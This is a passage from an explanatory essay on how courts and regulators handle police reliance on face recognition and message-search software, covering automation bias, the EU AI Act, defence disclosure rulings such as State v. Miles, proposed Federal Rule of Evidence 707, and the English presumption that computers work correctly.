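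It's less clear how the Act treats software that searches messages. One of the Act's high-risk categories is AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A threat detector arguably doesn't do that, since it only selects messages for an officer to read. If the detector falls outside every high-risk category, the oversight rules won't apply to it, even though it can hide an alibi more thoroughly than a system that assesses evidence already in the file.

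### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for requiring awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the bias directly. Developers have to make that awareness possible, but overreliance also depends on the workplace, which the police control. A good on-screen warning does little to help an officer who has four minutes for each case. A regulator can check that the warning exists and that officers attended a course, but neither check shows that an officer examined a particular match properly.

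Awareness may not help much even if it's real, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias didn't significantly reduce their omission errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that bias is also hard to prove in a single decision. An officer who agrees with a wrong match may have deferred to the software or made the same mistake by eye. This is a serious problem for a defendant trying to show that bias affected his case.

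This is less of a problem for a regulator, who could test a whole unit instead. Suppose a police force mixed 50 searches with known answers into its ordinary work, and the software's top candidate was wrong in 20 of them. If officers accepted 12 of those 20, the force would know it had a problem, even though nobody could say why any one officer had agreed. The force could isolate the software's influence by giving other officers the same faces without scores or ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to research on how people use AI, and such tests would be a practical way to apply that research.

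### The defence's access to the other candidates

Defendants can challenge a face search only if they know about it. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes the case of Willie Lynch, whom Florida police used face recognition to identify as a drug dealer. They didn't tell him that the system had given the match only one star for confidence. In 2018 a Florida appeal court rejected his *Brady* claim about the undisclosed results, which included other possible matches, because he hadn't shown a reasonable probability that disclosing them would have changed the verdict. That is hard for a defendant to show without a chance to investigate the other people.

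New Jersey's highest court took a broader view in *State v. Tybear Miles*, decided in June 2026. Police investigating a murder in Jersey City had shown street footage to an informant, who hadn't seen the shooting. He recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave them the man's Instagram name. The police ran the profile picture through face recognition and recorded a "positive match" with Miles.

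The printouts were less conclusive. They appeared to show two searches, each with ten results ranked by similarity. Pictures of Miles filled the first five places in one list, but in the other he was eighth. Even a correct match would have identified only the man in the Instagram picture. Several men were near the victim that night, no witness identified Miles as the gunman, and a passer-by had given police a note blaming someone called Collins.

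Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they wouldn't use it at trial. The court unanimously disagreed and held that prosecutors had to disclose the software used, what was known about its error rates, its operator, the original and edited pictures, and the matches. Justice Fasciale wrote that this information could help Miles to question the identifications, criticise the investigation or argue that somebody else was guilty. He added that, in most cases, a fair trial would require at least this much information.

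The court didn't order prosecutors to hand over the source code. Miles's lawyer admitted he didn't yet know whether he needed it, and he can ask again if he shows a specific need. This order of priorities seems sensible, because the seven people ranked above Miles are much easier to investigate than a million lines of code and may matter more.

The decisions differ in large part because Lynch had to show that the evidence might have changed the verdict, while New Jersey requires prosecutors to disclose relevant material. But neither rule helps a defendant who doesn't know that a search took place. Lesley reports that police sometimes describe face recognition only as "investigative means", much as Kilmer did, and that a Michigan court rejected a request for information about it because the request was too speculative.

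Judges may also issue warrants without being told that face recognition was used to identify a suspect. In Cleveland, police investigating the murder of Blake Story had footage that didn't show the killer's face. Six days later, cameras elsewhere recorded a man with a similar build, hair, clothes and walk. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that a face search on this second recording returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Police then got a warrant to search his home, where they found a gun. Their application didn't mention face recognition or the other people in the search results.

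A judge excluded the evidence in January 2025, comparing the match to an anonymous tip. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, an appeal court reversed that decision in September because the judge hadn't decided whether the omissions were deliberate or reckless, or whether the rest of the application was enough. The case was still before the courts in April 2026, when NACDL (2026), an association of defence lawyers, filed a brief. The match concerned the man in the second recording, so the police still had to show that he was the killer.

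### Trusting the machine in court

American federal courts require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party can avoid this test by presenting a computer's output without an expert. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same test to machine output that amounts to an expert opinion.

After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee responsible for proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the parent committee sent the proposal back for further study in June. The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), and the committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707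 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Even if it were in force, the rule would do little about the errors in these cases. Police mostly use face searches to find a suspect, then present witnesses at trial instead of the software's output. Prosecutors in the Miles case planned to do this. The rule also couldn't apply to a message that the software never flagged, since nobody would offer it as evidence.

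Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts returned to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This presumption saves time when nobody disputes the record, such as a phone bill, but it is much harsher on a defendant when the other side controls the computer and the records of its faults.

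Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could show shortfalls in branch accounts that didn't exist, and courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that used its figures. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested that new rules might cover evidence generated by software but exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

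That distinction makes sense for Horizon, where the software's figures were the evidence. It works less well for search software. A text message can be genuine even if the program that selected it left out the reply. Proving that the computer works properly might not reveal the omission either. The inspectors who examined the Serious Fraud Office's punctuation fault concluded that Autonomy had worked as its designers intended.

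### Who has to look for what was missed

Most of these rules restrict what people may do with a flag. Few require anyone to look beyond it.

| Rule | Does it restrict acting on a flag? | Does it require a search for what was missed? |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky ruling | Yes, it bars arrest on an uncorroborated face match | No |
| Detroit settlement | Yes, it requires independent evidence for lineups and arrests | No, though it required an audit of past arrests |
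| *Yalçınkaya* | Yes, it bars a near-automatic inference of guilt | No, but the defence must have a fair chance to challenge the data |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the relevant provisions apply | No |
| New Jersey ruling | No | No, but the defence can investigate the other candidates |
| Proposed rule 707 | Only when a party offers the output in court | No |
| English presumption about computers | No, it favours trusting the output | No |
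| English duty to pursue reasonable lines of inquiry | Not directly | Yes, where a search is reasonable |

Courts have had more opportunity to deal with wrong flags than with missed evidence, because a person who is wrongly flagged can sue. Osorio, for example, knew that he hadn't been in Kentucky. But a prisoner whose alibi is in an unread message may not remember sending it, and if the police don't know about it either, nobody can bring the case.

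The English duty avoids this difficulty because it applies before anyone knows what a search will find. A detective in Kilmer's position would have had to consider whether a man who lived in Nebraska was at a Kentucky bank on 30 August, and could reasonably have started by calling his employer. The duty is less exact for a phone with 100,000 messages, because "reasonable" doesn't specify how many of them an officer must read or how much the software may miss.
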